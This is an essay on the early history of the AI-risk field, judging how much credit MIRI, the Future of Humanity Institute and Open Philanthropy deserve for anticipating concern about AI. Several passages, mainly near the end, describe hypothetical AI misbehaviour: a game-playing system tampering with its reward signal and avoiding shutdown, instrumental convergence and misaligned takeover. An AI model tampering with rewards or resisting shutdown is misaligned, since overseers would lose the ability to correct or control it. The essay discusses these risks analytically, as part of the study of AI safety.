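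Bourgon says that the obstacles to an international agreement were so obvious that MIRI had long put more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress towards one. That judgment was defensible while hardly any politician had heard of the problem, which is a reason not to blame MIRI with hindsight for neglecting the public. Even in 2024, one contributor dissented in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. The contributor expected more from influencing AI companies and building scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within the next three years.

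### What the fire alarm essay predicted

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI recommended in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), had set out how he expected the world to react. He was answering people who thought it too soon to work on the safety of AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind. He argued that if they were waiting for a signal to start, it would never come.

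Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

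Yudkowsky then argued that no such signal would precede AGI, because even leading experts seldom see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and oversaw the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky had also asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers.

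His other evidence was a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while others who were asked the same about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that they had no real model of the future. A reader suggested, more charitably, that the first group had already given dates for a series of increasingly hard occupations and then had to put the last one later still.

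Yudkowsky's firm prediction in the essay is narrow. He wrote that there will be no unmistakable sign, until AGI is running, that everyone recognizes and that lets people act without fear of worrying too early. He gave no date for AGI and did not claim that public concern would stay low. He thought a flood of alarming results might eventually make it respectable to say that AGI was 15 or even 10 years off, and he allowed for more events like the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He expected plenty of warning signs but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

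The events of 2023 are consistent with that prediction. ChatGPT produced no agreement on how near AGI was, even among people who worked on AI safety. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews for the research organization FAR.AI, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI safety experts what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected something close to the language models of the day, and four expected something quite different. When MIRI polled most of its own researchers in the fall of 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, but one researcher said 52. Yudkowsky deserves only modest credit for the prediction, however, because experts rarely agree about when a technology will arrive.

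Other passages have proved less accurate. Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would come from terrible reasoning, start with something like a Hollywood movie and focus on fairly trivial dangers. The concern in 2023, whether or not it amounted to a panic, followed a real advance in AI, and some of it was about extinction. He expected authorities who had reasoned badly about AI to go on doing so after each new warning, a pattern he called the law of continued failure. Six years later his own institute found that policymakers' responses had been "pretty reasonable". He also assumed that by the time an AI seemed smart in conversation, it would already be an AGI. Many people found ChatGPT smart, but few experts thought it was an AGI.

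ChatGPT was a partial alarm, by Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of what an alarm does. It didn't show how much time was left, but it made the subject much safer to raise. After the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, officials could discuss it without fear of looking like cranks.

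Yudkowsky's essay is more useful as evidence of how well early decisions were made than as a forecast. He argued that people who say "later" tend to go on saying it, as he had learned from donors who always planned to give next year. He also argued that if everyone ever agreed AGI was near, the problem would probably no longer be neglected, and latecomers could add little. These reasons for starting early were available in 2017 and would have been just as good if ChatGPT had never appeared. They are a weaker guide to what the early workers should have done with their time, because someone who expects no event to persuade the world has little reason to prepare for one.

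### Garfinkel's review and the replies to it

In April 2022, Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", an essay that treated humanity's defeat by AI as all but certain. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried about its effect on newcomers. He put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. That June, five months before ChatGPT's release, he published a review arguing that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

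Two of his examples are the early forecasts about nanotechnology and the institute's own AI, both of which failed. The next is a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with a few deep insights, working on something like "a brain in a box in a basement", would create a program that rewrote its own code and soon transformed the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. Garfinkel judged that the following decade supported Hanson on this point, since recent progress had needed enormous amounts of both, though he noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand that now looks like a dead end.

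Garfinkel's remaining examples are disputed. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments at the time had too many gaps to support such a figure. Around 2016 Yudkowsky relied heavily on coherence arguments, which start from the theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximizing some single quantity. Garfinkel sided with critics who think little or nothing follows from the theorem about how real AI systems will behave. He also found no place where Yudkowsky had publicly taken this record into account when judging AI risk.

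Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately picked bad examples and that a fuller survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would have to correct something in the review.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, answered that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided making large claims, and that people like Yudkowsky had raised the questions they now answered so carefully. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he would correct for that and then take the worldview seriously. He added that the effective altruism community had moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's views in the previous decade. This shift is weaker evidence for those views than it looks,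 because Yudkowsky had done so much to shape the community that its agreement was hardly independent.

Garfinkel replied that he did not dispute Yudkowsky's originality, only the numbers. Another participant explained why they matter. If catastrophe from AI is 99.99% likely, work to stop an engineered pandemic from ending humanity makes a difference in only one future in 10,000. If it is less than 50% likely, the same work keeps more than half its value. A donor choosing between the two causes would need to know which estimate to believe.

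Other readers objected to the choice of cases. One pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned his earliest views many times, and that he asked readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The same reader noted that the forecast about the institute's own AI included the caveat that it was "only a guess". This reader still found the arguments about sudden progress convincing, and was sure somebody could write an equally damaging list about any leader of the movement. Someone else replied that a disowned prediction is still part of the record.

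The objection does weaken Garfinkel's conclusion. A list of someone's wrong forecasts doesn't show how often he is right, or even whether he is too alarmed more often than too calm. Yudkowsky was too calm at least once. After the program AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, he concluded that general learning methods would go further than he had thought. But the age of the early forecasts matters less for judging MIRI's strategy. They may be weak evidence of how far to trust Yudkowsky in 2022, but the institute's founders relied on them when they first planned to build the technology that MIRI now wants governments to prohibit.

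### Early about what?

A forecast can be right about a danger but wrong about its timing, its cause or how to prevent it. Suppose someone warned in 1990 that a city would flood, expected a dam to burst by 1995 and raised money to reinforce it. If the sea instead came over the harbor wall in 2020, that person would deserve credit for taking floods seriously, but reinforcing the dam would not have protected anyone from that flood.

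MIRI was right that advanced AI deserved serious study, and it said so long before most scientists agreed. The first dates it predicted were wrong, and Yudkowsky later argued that nobody could forecast such dates with confidence. Its record on how events would unfold is mixed and still incomplete. Progress came from large companies with vast data and computing power, not from small groups of programmers. But the fear that AI would speed up its own development persists. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a very fast transition likely once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

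Being early to warn about AI risk earns MIRI the least credit on the question of what to do about it. In a little over two decades, MIRI tried in turn to build AI before anyone else, solve alignment through mathematics, solve it through engineering, and stop the technology altogether. Its leaders dropped the first three as their main effort because they had lost faith in them. They deserve credit for changing course rather than staying with a failing program. But the public concern of 2023 came too late to test those three approaches. Nor did it bring about a halt, since governments responded with safety institutes and a declaration rather than a ban on frontier development.

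### The case for credit

MIRI's best claim to credit rests more on people and ideas than on any of its plans. Before 2014, people who suspected that AI could threaten humanity had very few places to discuss it, and LessWrong was the liveliest. Yudkowsky also attracted readers with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. Ngo thinks it did more to recruit people who could think clearly about alignment than later efforts to win over prestigious people.

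Several people who worked at or with MIRI later became influential elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute until 2015, then joined Open Philanthropy, where he came to direct grants on AI policy. Buck Shlegeris, one of the people Matthews met at Google, worked at MIRI before helping to found Redwood Research. MIRI also helped set up Redwood's office space. Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic, where he leads a research team. Paul Christiano, who wrote a paper on logic with MIRI researchers in 2013, later ran alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. MIRI also had early links to the founders of DeepMind.

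Some of the ideas have also lasted. Researchers still use the concept of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed it alongside Yudkowsky, so MIRI shares the credit. In a later retrospective, discussed in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo criticizes the field but still praises the early community for its intellectual clarity. He points to the idea that a trained system might acquire goals different from those its designers trained it on, which is now so familiar that people forget it was new.

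It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, but the thread under Garfinkel's review offers a little evidence. A defender of Yudkowsky guessed that without him the community would not have its habit of putting probabilities on forecasts. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky started his main series of essays in 2006, after Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and prediction markets in 1996, and after Philip Tetlock had published his study of expert forecasting in 2005. A public betting site called Long Bets was also running by 2003. A third participant had learned to use probabilities from Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan, and had never read Yudkowsky's essays. The defender conceded that the strong version of the claim was wrong, but still thought Yudkowsky had done more than any other individual to establish the habit.

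The same correction probably applies to much of MIRI's influence. Hanson, Omohundro and Bostrom were also thinking about powerful AI, and several of the recruits might have found the subject a few years later through Bostrom's book or effective altruism. MIRI still deserves substantial credit for speeding up the field's growth. A researcher who started in 2012 instead of 2016 had four more years of experience when ChatGPT appeared, and could train others in the meantime. This made a small field larger and more experienced, but whether the public then became worried depended on events that MIRI did not control.

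### Criticism from inside the field

Many of the AI safety experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 criticized MIRI. He approached several people at the institute, but none was available, so the interviews include no response from MIRI. He chose interviewees partly because they were easy to reach and had diverse opinions, and he warned readers not to treat the results as a scientific survey.

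Nine of the 17 thought that the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those in Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two objected to MIRI's use of idealized models of agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect reasoner that no computer could run. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past purely theoretical projects had not worked well, and he expected the same of the current ones. Jamie Bernardi observed that modern AI gets its power from huge amounts of human data, whereas the early writers had imagined an agent that reasons its way to intelligence from first principles.

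Hubinger, who used to work at MIRI, defended its choice to work on theory. He said that when MIRI did most of its theoretical work, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and theory was the best anyone could do. He now thinks the best work is all empirical, but says empirical work looked far less promising three or four years earlier. His defense applies better to the mathematical work of 2013–2016 than to the private program that followed, since language models were improving quickly by 2020.

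Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, criticized the secrecy and took it as a sign that the results were not very good. She argued that researchers who hide their work get little feedback from people with other perspectives, and that those with an impressive result are tempted to share it. Soares's 2020 admission fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, since an institute that truly feared speeding up AI would have had the most reason to hide its best results.

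The interviewees disagreed about how MIRI and its allies spoke to the public. Four thought some voices in the field were too extreme, and Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster was one of their examples. David Krueger thought the field was too timid, because talk of AI taking over gets attention and expresses the concern clearly. Two people complained that jargon such as "p(doom)" put outsiders off, though Schumer's question in the Senate suggests that it didn't put off all of them.

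Three interviewees said the field had underestimated what the public and governments could do. Bernardi blamed rationalists' general distrust of government, and the activist Holly Elmore suspected that technical people had persuaded themselves that the world needed the work they enjoyed. Ben Cottier added that AI safety should have been better prepared for AI risk becoming mainstream, with clearer arguments and ready answers to objections. If he is right, MIRI missed part of the benefit of its twenty-year head start.

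### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

MIRI made its largest attempt to reach the public in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to control a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods, and that countries should agree not to build one. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller and won praise from people far outside the field, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Some reviewers found the case clear and frightening, and others dismissed it as science fiction. Some critics who also worry about AI thought that the book relied on analogies older than modern language models, and that its arguments did not support the certainty of its title.

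The book's core argument had been online for well over a decade, in essays that few people outside a small community read. The book was written more plainly than those essays and had a commercial publisher and an organized campaign behind it. But it was also written for readers who had talked to a chatbot and seen Hinton on the news, and it would probably have sold far fewer copies without them. Nobody would have written it in that form if MIRI had not been preoccupied with the subject for so long.

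## The Future of Humanity Institute and Bostrom's Superintelligence

MIRI's early writing mostly reached people who sought it out. FHI was part of Oxford University, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*. Of the three early organizations, FHI is the most likely to have brought the case about AI risk to powerful people before ChatGPT was released. The events that followed the book are fairly well documented, but they support FHI's claim to credit less clearly than people often assume.

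### A three-year project

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin, provided through what is now the Oxford Martin School. The fullest history is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) by Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. He finds it surprising that the institute started at all, since academic funders prefer topics with prestige and a track record. In its early years FHI had a director and three salaried researchers, who spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European Union grant paid for it. In 2006 FHI also started Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong later grew, so MIRI shares the credit for that community with FHI.

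AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew into a book of its own. At FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011, attendees received an early manuscript, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk. Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another conference FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.

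The institute then grew quickly. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and at its peak it had about 40 staff, including a team on AI governance under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. But the university's philosophy faculty was slow to hire, and much of the second grant went unspent. One FHI administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get a small, already approved grant into the institute's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and in 2021 the governance team left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI was shrinking when ChatGPT appeared, and much of whatever influence it had on the response came through people who had already left. It closed on April 16, 2024.

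Sandberg is modest about some of FHI's influence. He writes that the institute was often not the only early actor, and that many outside associates did "the lion's share" of the field-building. He thinks progress in AI "vindicated to some extent" the institute's early decision to take the subject seriously. That is a fair claim about the institute's forecast, but it doesn't show how much influence the institute had.

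Sandberg is less careful when he lists concepts that he says FHI invented, including existential risk, astronomical waste (the value lost when humanity delays settling the universe) and exploratory engineering (working out what future machines could do from known physics). By Sandberg's own dates, Bostrom published on existential risk in 2002 and astronomical waste in 2003, before FHI existed, and Eric Drexler was already a pioneer of exploratory engineering when he joined in 2011. Bostrom would probably have had many of his ideas in any job that left him time to write. FHI gave him that time, along with colleagues who tested and extended his ideas.

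Sandberg also lists contacts with governments. FHI staff gave evidence to the British parliament, and a prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by FHI's Toby Ord, in a speech at the United Nations. These contacts show that officials were interested, but not whether they did anything differently afterward. Press coverage adds little independent support. The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* credits Bostrom in its headline, but its account of the institute's closure comes from Sandberg.

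### From the book to the first grants

Bostrom wrote a book, Musk and Gates endorsed it, leading researchers met and signed a letter, and Musk paid for research. Accounts usually give these events in that order, which is not quite right.

On August 3, 2014, Musk tweeted that *Superintelligence* was worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, 2014). The book was not yet on sale in the United States, according to Newcomb's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Sandberg includes a photograph of Bostrom and a colleague, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, mailing copies to "various people" that year. Musk may have been one of them, but the recipients are not named in the caption.

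The claim that the book made Musk worry is only an inference. He had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build human-level AI, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* noted at the time. He also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book with a similar warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, he said he had had "extreme concerns" about AI for a long time, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. He also traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google's Larry Page, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). His testimony served his case, so it is somewhat weaker evidence. Still, the investment and his recommendation of Barrat's book suggest that he was already interested in the subject when he read Bostrom. His tweet certainly gave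 the book more publicity than any academic publisher could have bought.

The next event was a meeting in Puerto Rico from January 2 to 5, 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, ran it with support from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven members of the scientific committee, including Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and all three founders of DeepMind. None of the eleven worked at FHI. Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's essays drew him into the subject, so the online community did more than the book to win his support.

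At least six FHI researchers nevertheless attended, and Bostrom and Musk both spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) also claimed to have helped organize the meeting and write its technical agenda. The Future of Life Institute's lists of organizers include nobody from FHI, but Daniel Dewey, one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, wrote the meeting's research priorities with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. Hassabis and Russell had both spoken at FHI events years earlier, which may have made them more willing to join the committee. Outsiders don't know how much Bostrom's arguments influenced the other guests, because the organizers admitted no journalists and asked participants not to share one another's remarks. Some guests had come to discuss jobs or the law, which were separate themes of the meeting.

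By January 11, more than 70 people had signed the open letter that came out of it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the president of the main American association for AI research, along with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The letter was worded so broadly that GiveWell staff were unsure what the signers feared. The broad wording helped make the subject respectable, but it also means the signatures cannot count as endorsements of Bostrom's argument.

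Four days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about eight times what MIRI received in 2014. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reports his explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. If that was his real reason, the letter influenced the gift more than the book did, and the credit belongs largely to the people who persuaded the researchers to sign. But a donor may prefer to cite experts publicly even when something else convinced him.

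Gates became involved only after the meeting and the gift, so he cannot have caused either. The LessWrong discussion *Bill Gates* quotes his January 21 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, in which he placed himself in "the Elon Musk, Bill Joy camp" but opposed slowing AI down. Joy, a computer scientist, had written a famous warning about new technologies in 2000, so Gates had at least one other source for the worry. According to Emerj's *Bill Gates on Artificial Intelligence*, he recommended *Superintelligence* on March 29 at a forum in China where Musk also spoke. One participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that Gates's interest would lead to action, because he might be too busy with threats he ranked higher.

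Musk's money paid for the first grants program aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the institute set aside $6 million, received nearly 300 applications and funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. It thought some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but was far from sure that most would. The link between Musk's gift and the research is therefore the best documented in the chain and has the clearest counterfactual effect.

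FHI researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. Dewey helped administer the program while he worked at FHI. Open Philanthropy disclosed this, along with several friendships between its staff and applicants, and was satisfied that the review panel had chosen proposals on quality. But FHI's growth after 2015 is poor evidence that outsiders had independently come to value its work, because some of the money came through a program that its people had helped set up.

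Luck mattered most at the start of the chain, when one very rich reader took up the book. Suppose, for illustration, that FHI sent copies to 100 wealthy or influential people, each with a 1% chance of making a gift as large as Musk's. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one such gift would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. FHI could then reasonably have expected a donor, though it could not have predicted who it would be. If each reader's chance was 0.1%, the figure drops to about 10%, and the gift was mostly luck. Nobody knows which of these chances is closer to the truth. Gates, who was richer than Musk, recommended the book but made no comparable gift that year, so a famous reader's approval did not guarantee money.

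### Would someone else have made the argument?

The central idea was decades old. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who builds a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He wrote that it would be the last invention anyone needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

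The later statements came closer together. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon after. Russell and Norvig asked in their standard textbook in 1995 what would happen if AI research succeeded. In a 2000 essay in *Wired*, Joy urged people to give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Steve Omohundro set out an early version of instrumental convergence in 2008. In April 2014, some months before Bostrom's book, Russell, Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in the *Huffington Post* that creating AI might be the last big event in human history.

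The sociologist Robert Merton would have expected this repetition. In papers from the early 1960s, he argued that most scientific discoveries are "multiples", made independently by two or more people, and that in many apparent exceptions a rival stopped working after seeing the first result in print. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. In about a fifth of them, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart. If AI risk followed the same pattern, somebody else would eventually have done Bostrom's work, though possibly not for another decade.

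The comparison has weaknesses. Merton counted only discoveries that somebody repeated, so his intervals don't cover ideas that would have stayed lost. He also studied results that other scientists could check, but nobody in 2014 could test a claim about superintelligence. The later writers on AI risk were not independent of the earlier ones or of FHI. Vinge drew on Good, and Russell had spoken at FHI's conference before he signed the *Huffington Post* article.

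Russell is still the best guide to how long the delay might have been. He had the scientific standing that Bostrom, a philosopher, lacked, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book arguing that the danger was real. If he would have written it anyway, FHI brought forward a serious book by about five years. If his interest owed much to FHI, the delay could have been longer. If the April 2014 article would have led to a similar meeting and letter on its own, researchers might have been won over only a year or two later. On most of these assumptions, a respected advocate would have published the argument before ChatGPT appeared.

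However, having an idea is only part of starting a research field. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but they had little effect until three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Turing, Wiener and Good were far more eminent than anyone at FHI, but no field grew out of their warnings. A warning in a lecture or an essay doesn't give an interested graduate student anything to work on next.

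Bostrom turned the warnings into arguments academics could work on. In a 2012 paper he named and defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. He also developed the instrumental convergence thesis from Omohundro's argument. Once the claims had names and stated premises, critics could attack a particular step and supporters could try to repair it. Others had already done part of this, and Sandberg himself describes FHI as formalizing discussions from the wider AI safety community. But as an Oxford professor, Bostrom could publish the arguments in journals and with a university press, where people who would never have read LessWrong might take them seriously.

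The institution may have been the hardest part to replace. FHI employed people to think about AI risk for years before other universities would, and from 2018 it also funded doctoral students and ran a two-year program for young researchers. CSER at Cambridge is weak evidence that a substitute was on the way in 2012, because its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator and was instrumental in setting CSER up. FHI was also lucky that James Martin was willing to fund an untested institute, which would have been hard to repeat.

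Merton also gives a reason not to discount the vocabulary too heavily. He thought scientific geniuses made many discoveries that many other people would otherwise have made separately. Bostrom might fit that description. Other people could have come up with information hazards (the harm that true information can do) and the unilateralist's curse (the danger that one overoptimistic member of a group will act for everyone). But it might have taken several people, working at different times, to replace what one institute produced in about a decade.

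### Garfinkel's criticism of the book's arguments

By 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI who would review Yudkowsky's record in 2022, was questioning the case in *Superintelligence*. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the effective altruist career advice organization 80,000 Hours, presents his objections. He thought the classic arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimization power", and on toy thought experiments. They often assumed that a single system would suddenly leap far ahead of everything else. If abilities instead improved gradually across many systems, people would probably see small failures before catastrophic ones and have a chance to learn from them.

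Garfinkel also thought the arguments fitted machine learning poorly. The classic examples depend on the difficulty of writing down exactly what people want. But engineers already train systems to recognize faces and fly helicopters, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do either. He saw no obvious reason why training could not capture human preferences too.

Another objection concerned the claim that most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do harm. Garfinkel compared it to predicting how engineers will build an airplane by counting possible designs. If a plane has ten windows that can each be open or closed, at least one window is open in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible arrangements. Planes nevertheless fly with their windows closed, because engineers do not pick arrangements at random. The risk from AI similarly depends on whether the process that produces a system tends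 to select harmless goals, which cannot be determined by counting the possible goals.

These objections weaken the book's argument without refuting its conclusion. A system can represent what people want without being disposed to do it, and training might produce a goal that matches human wishes only in familiar situations. Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some newer arguments, but many of them rested on a few recent blog posts. He would not have been comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers based on those posts alone. He still supported expanding the field, because the danger was plausible and few people were working on it. Drexler had already argued in a 2019 FHI report that engineers might get most of the benefits of superintelligence from collections of specialized services, with little need for the goal-driven agents of the classic scenarios.

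By then the conclusion had been circulating for years. In his interview with Levy, Gates had described the long-term problem as an AI that controls resources and has goals that conflict with people's, which is close to a one-sentence summary of Bostrom's case. Garfinkel's criticism doesn't reduce the credit FHI deserves for drawing attention to the danger, because an argument can draw attention whether or not it is sound. Nor does it make publishing the book in 2014 a bad decision. The danger only had to be plausible enough to study, and in 2020 Garfinkel accepted that it was.

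The criticism weakens FHI's claim to foresight. Like MIRI, Bostrom may prove right about the danger but partly wrong about its source, and researchers who prepared for the danger he described may have worked on the wrong problems. The 2015 grants offer slight evidence of this. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning, the method behind most of the later progress, was somewhat underrepresented among the funded projects. But it suspected that small budgets had driven away some strong applicants, so Bostrom's book was at most part of the cause.

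Garfinkel's criticism also makes the early endorsements weaker evidence. The podcast's hosts noted that few skeptical experts had written down, point by point, where they thought the arguments failed. The arguments had attracted money and famous supporters well before they received close scrutiny. Musk's and Gates's approval therefore shows how widely the book had spread by 2015, but it adds very little to the case that its argument was right.

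## Open Philanthropy's grants and the growth of the field

Musk's gift in 2015 paid for a single round of research grants. From 2016, Open Philanthropy became the young field's main source of steady funding. Its staff published long explanations of what they hoped to achieve, many of them years before ChatGPT. These explanations are the best available evidence of how much the funder foresaw and how much was luck.

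### Six years of hesitation

GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But it did not consider MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, a strong opportunity for donors.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that MIRI's plan to give a superhuman AI carefully designed goals would probably end in disaster, because a theory never tested by experiment would have to work the first time. He put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument.

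Karnofsky thought AI tools were safer than AI agents. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent takes the action itself. Karnofsky complained that MIRI assumed advanced AI would be an agent, although nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He also expected MIRI's theory to be irrelevant by the time advanced AI arrived, and compared some of the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

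Karnofsky was as worried about the organization as he was about its arguments. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals for measuring its progress. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. He also warned of "survivorship bias", because people estimating what a new project might achieve tend to compare it with organizations they have heard of, most of which are unusually effective.

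He still called the reduction of extinction risks a promising cause. He advised donors who cared about it to set money aside in a fund and wait for better organizations. He did not suggest training people to be ready when the rest of the world took notice. A donor who followed his advice until 2023 would have had plenty of money but few experienced researchers to fund.

Calling the refusal a mistake for that reason would be outcome bias. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones MIRI had not yet answered clearly, and MIRI later gave up on the approach Karnofsky criticized. The delay is easier to criticize, because rejecting one organization was no reason to neglect the whole subject, which FHI was already working on.

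By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk. He recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was about "Pascal's Mugging", the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else (Karnofsky 2016). His new case for working on AI did not rely on a tiny chance.

### What Karnofsky expected in 2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy, an offshoot of GiveWell, would make AI risk a major priority. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more with moderate confidence, and at 1% or more with high confidence. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

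He had previously assumed that AI would change so much before then that early technical work would be useless. That assumption was much weaker if the technology might be only 20 years away, and conversations with researchers convinced him that some problems were already worth studying. For example, a sufficiently capable system trained to maximize its score in a video game might tamper with the score signal if that were easier than playing well. It might also avoid being switched off, since that would end the rewards. Engineers could miss the problem in testing, because the behavior might appear only once the system had enough ability and information about the world.

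Karnofsky particularly wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks. He thought this could matter later even if their first projects turned out to be unimportant. He also expected progress in AI to cause widespread concern, and thought many people would be intensely aware of the benefits and dangers of transformative AI once it was very close. He made these two points separately and never quite said that the first group should be ready to advise the second.

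That forecast was less obvious then than it may seem now, although it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, made a year later, that no signal would persuade everyone.

Karnofsky did not want publicity in 2016. He thought journalists had exaggerated the risks, and worried that more coverage would lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He thought regulating the AI of the day would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, but he was willing to fund careful analysis of the question even if it only produced arguments against regulation for the foreseeable future. The grants were therefore not meant to attract mainstream attention, and their success is better measured by whether they had produced useful people and institutions by the time that attention came.

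He listed several ways he might be wrong. AI companies and universities might do all the necessary work without the grants, and preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy. He also worried about an "echo chamber", because many of the people he relied on belonged to the effective altruism movement. Daniel Dewey, who helped with the program, had been at FHI and had been a research associate at MIRI.

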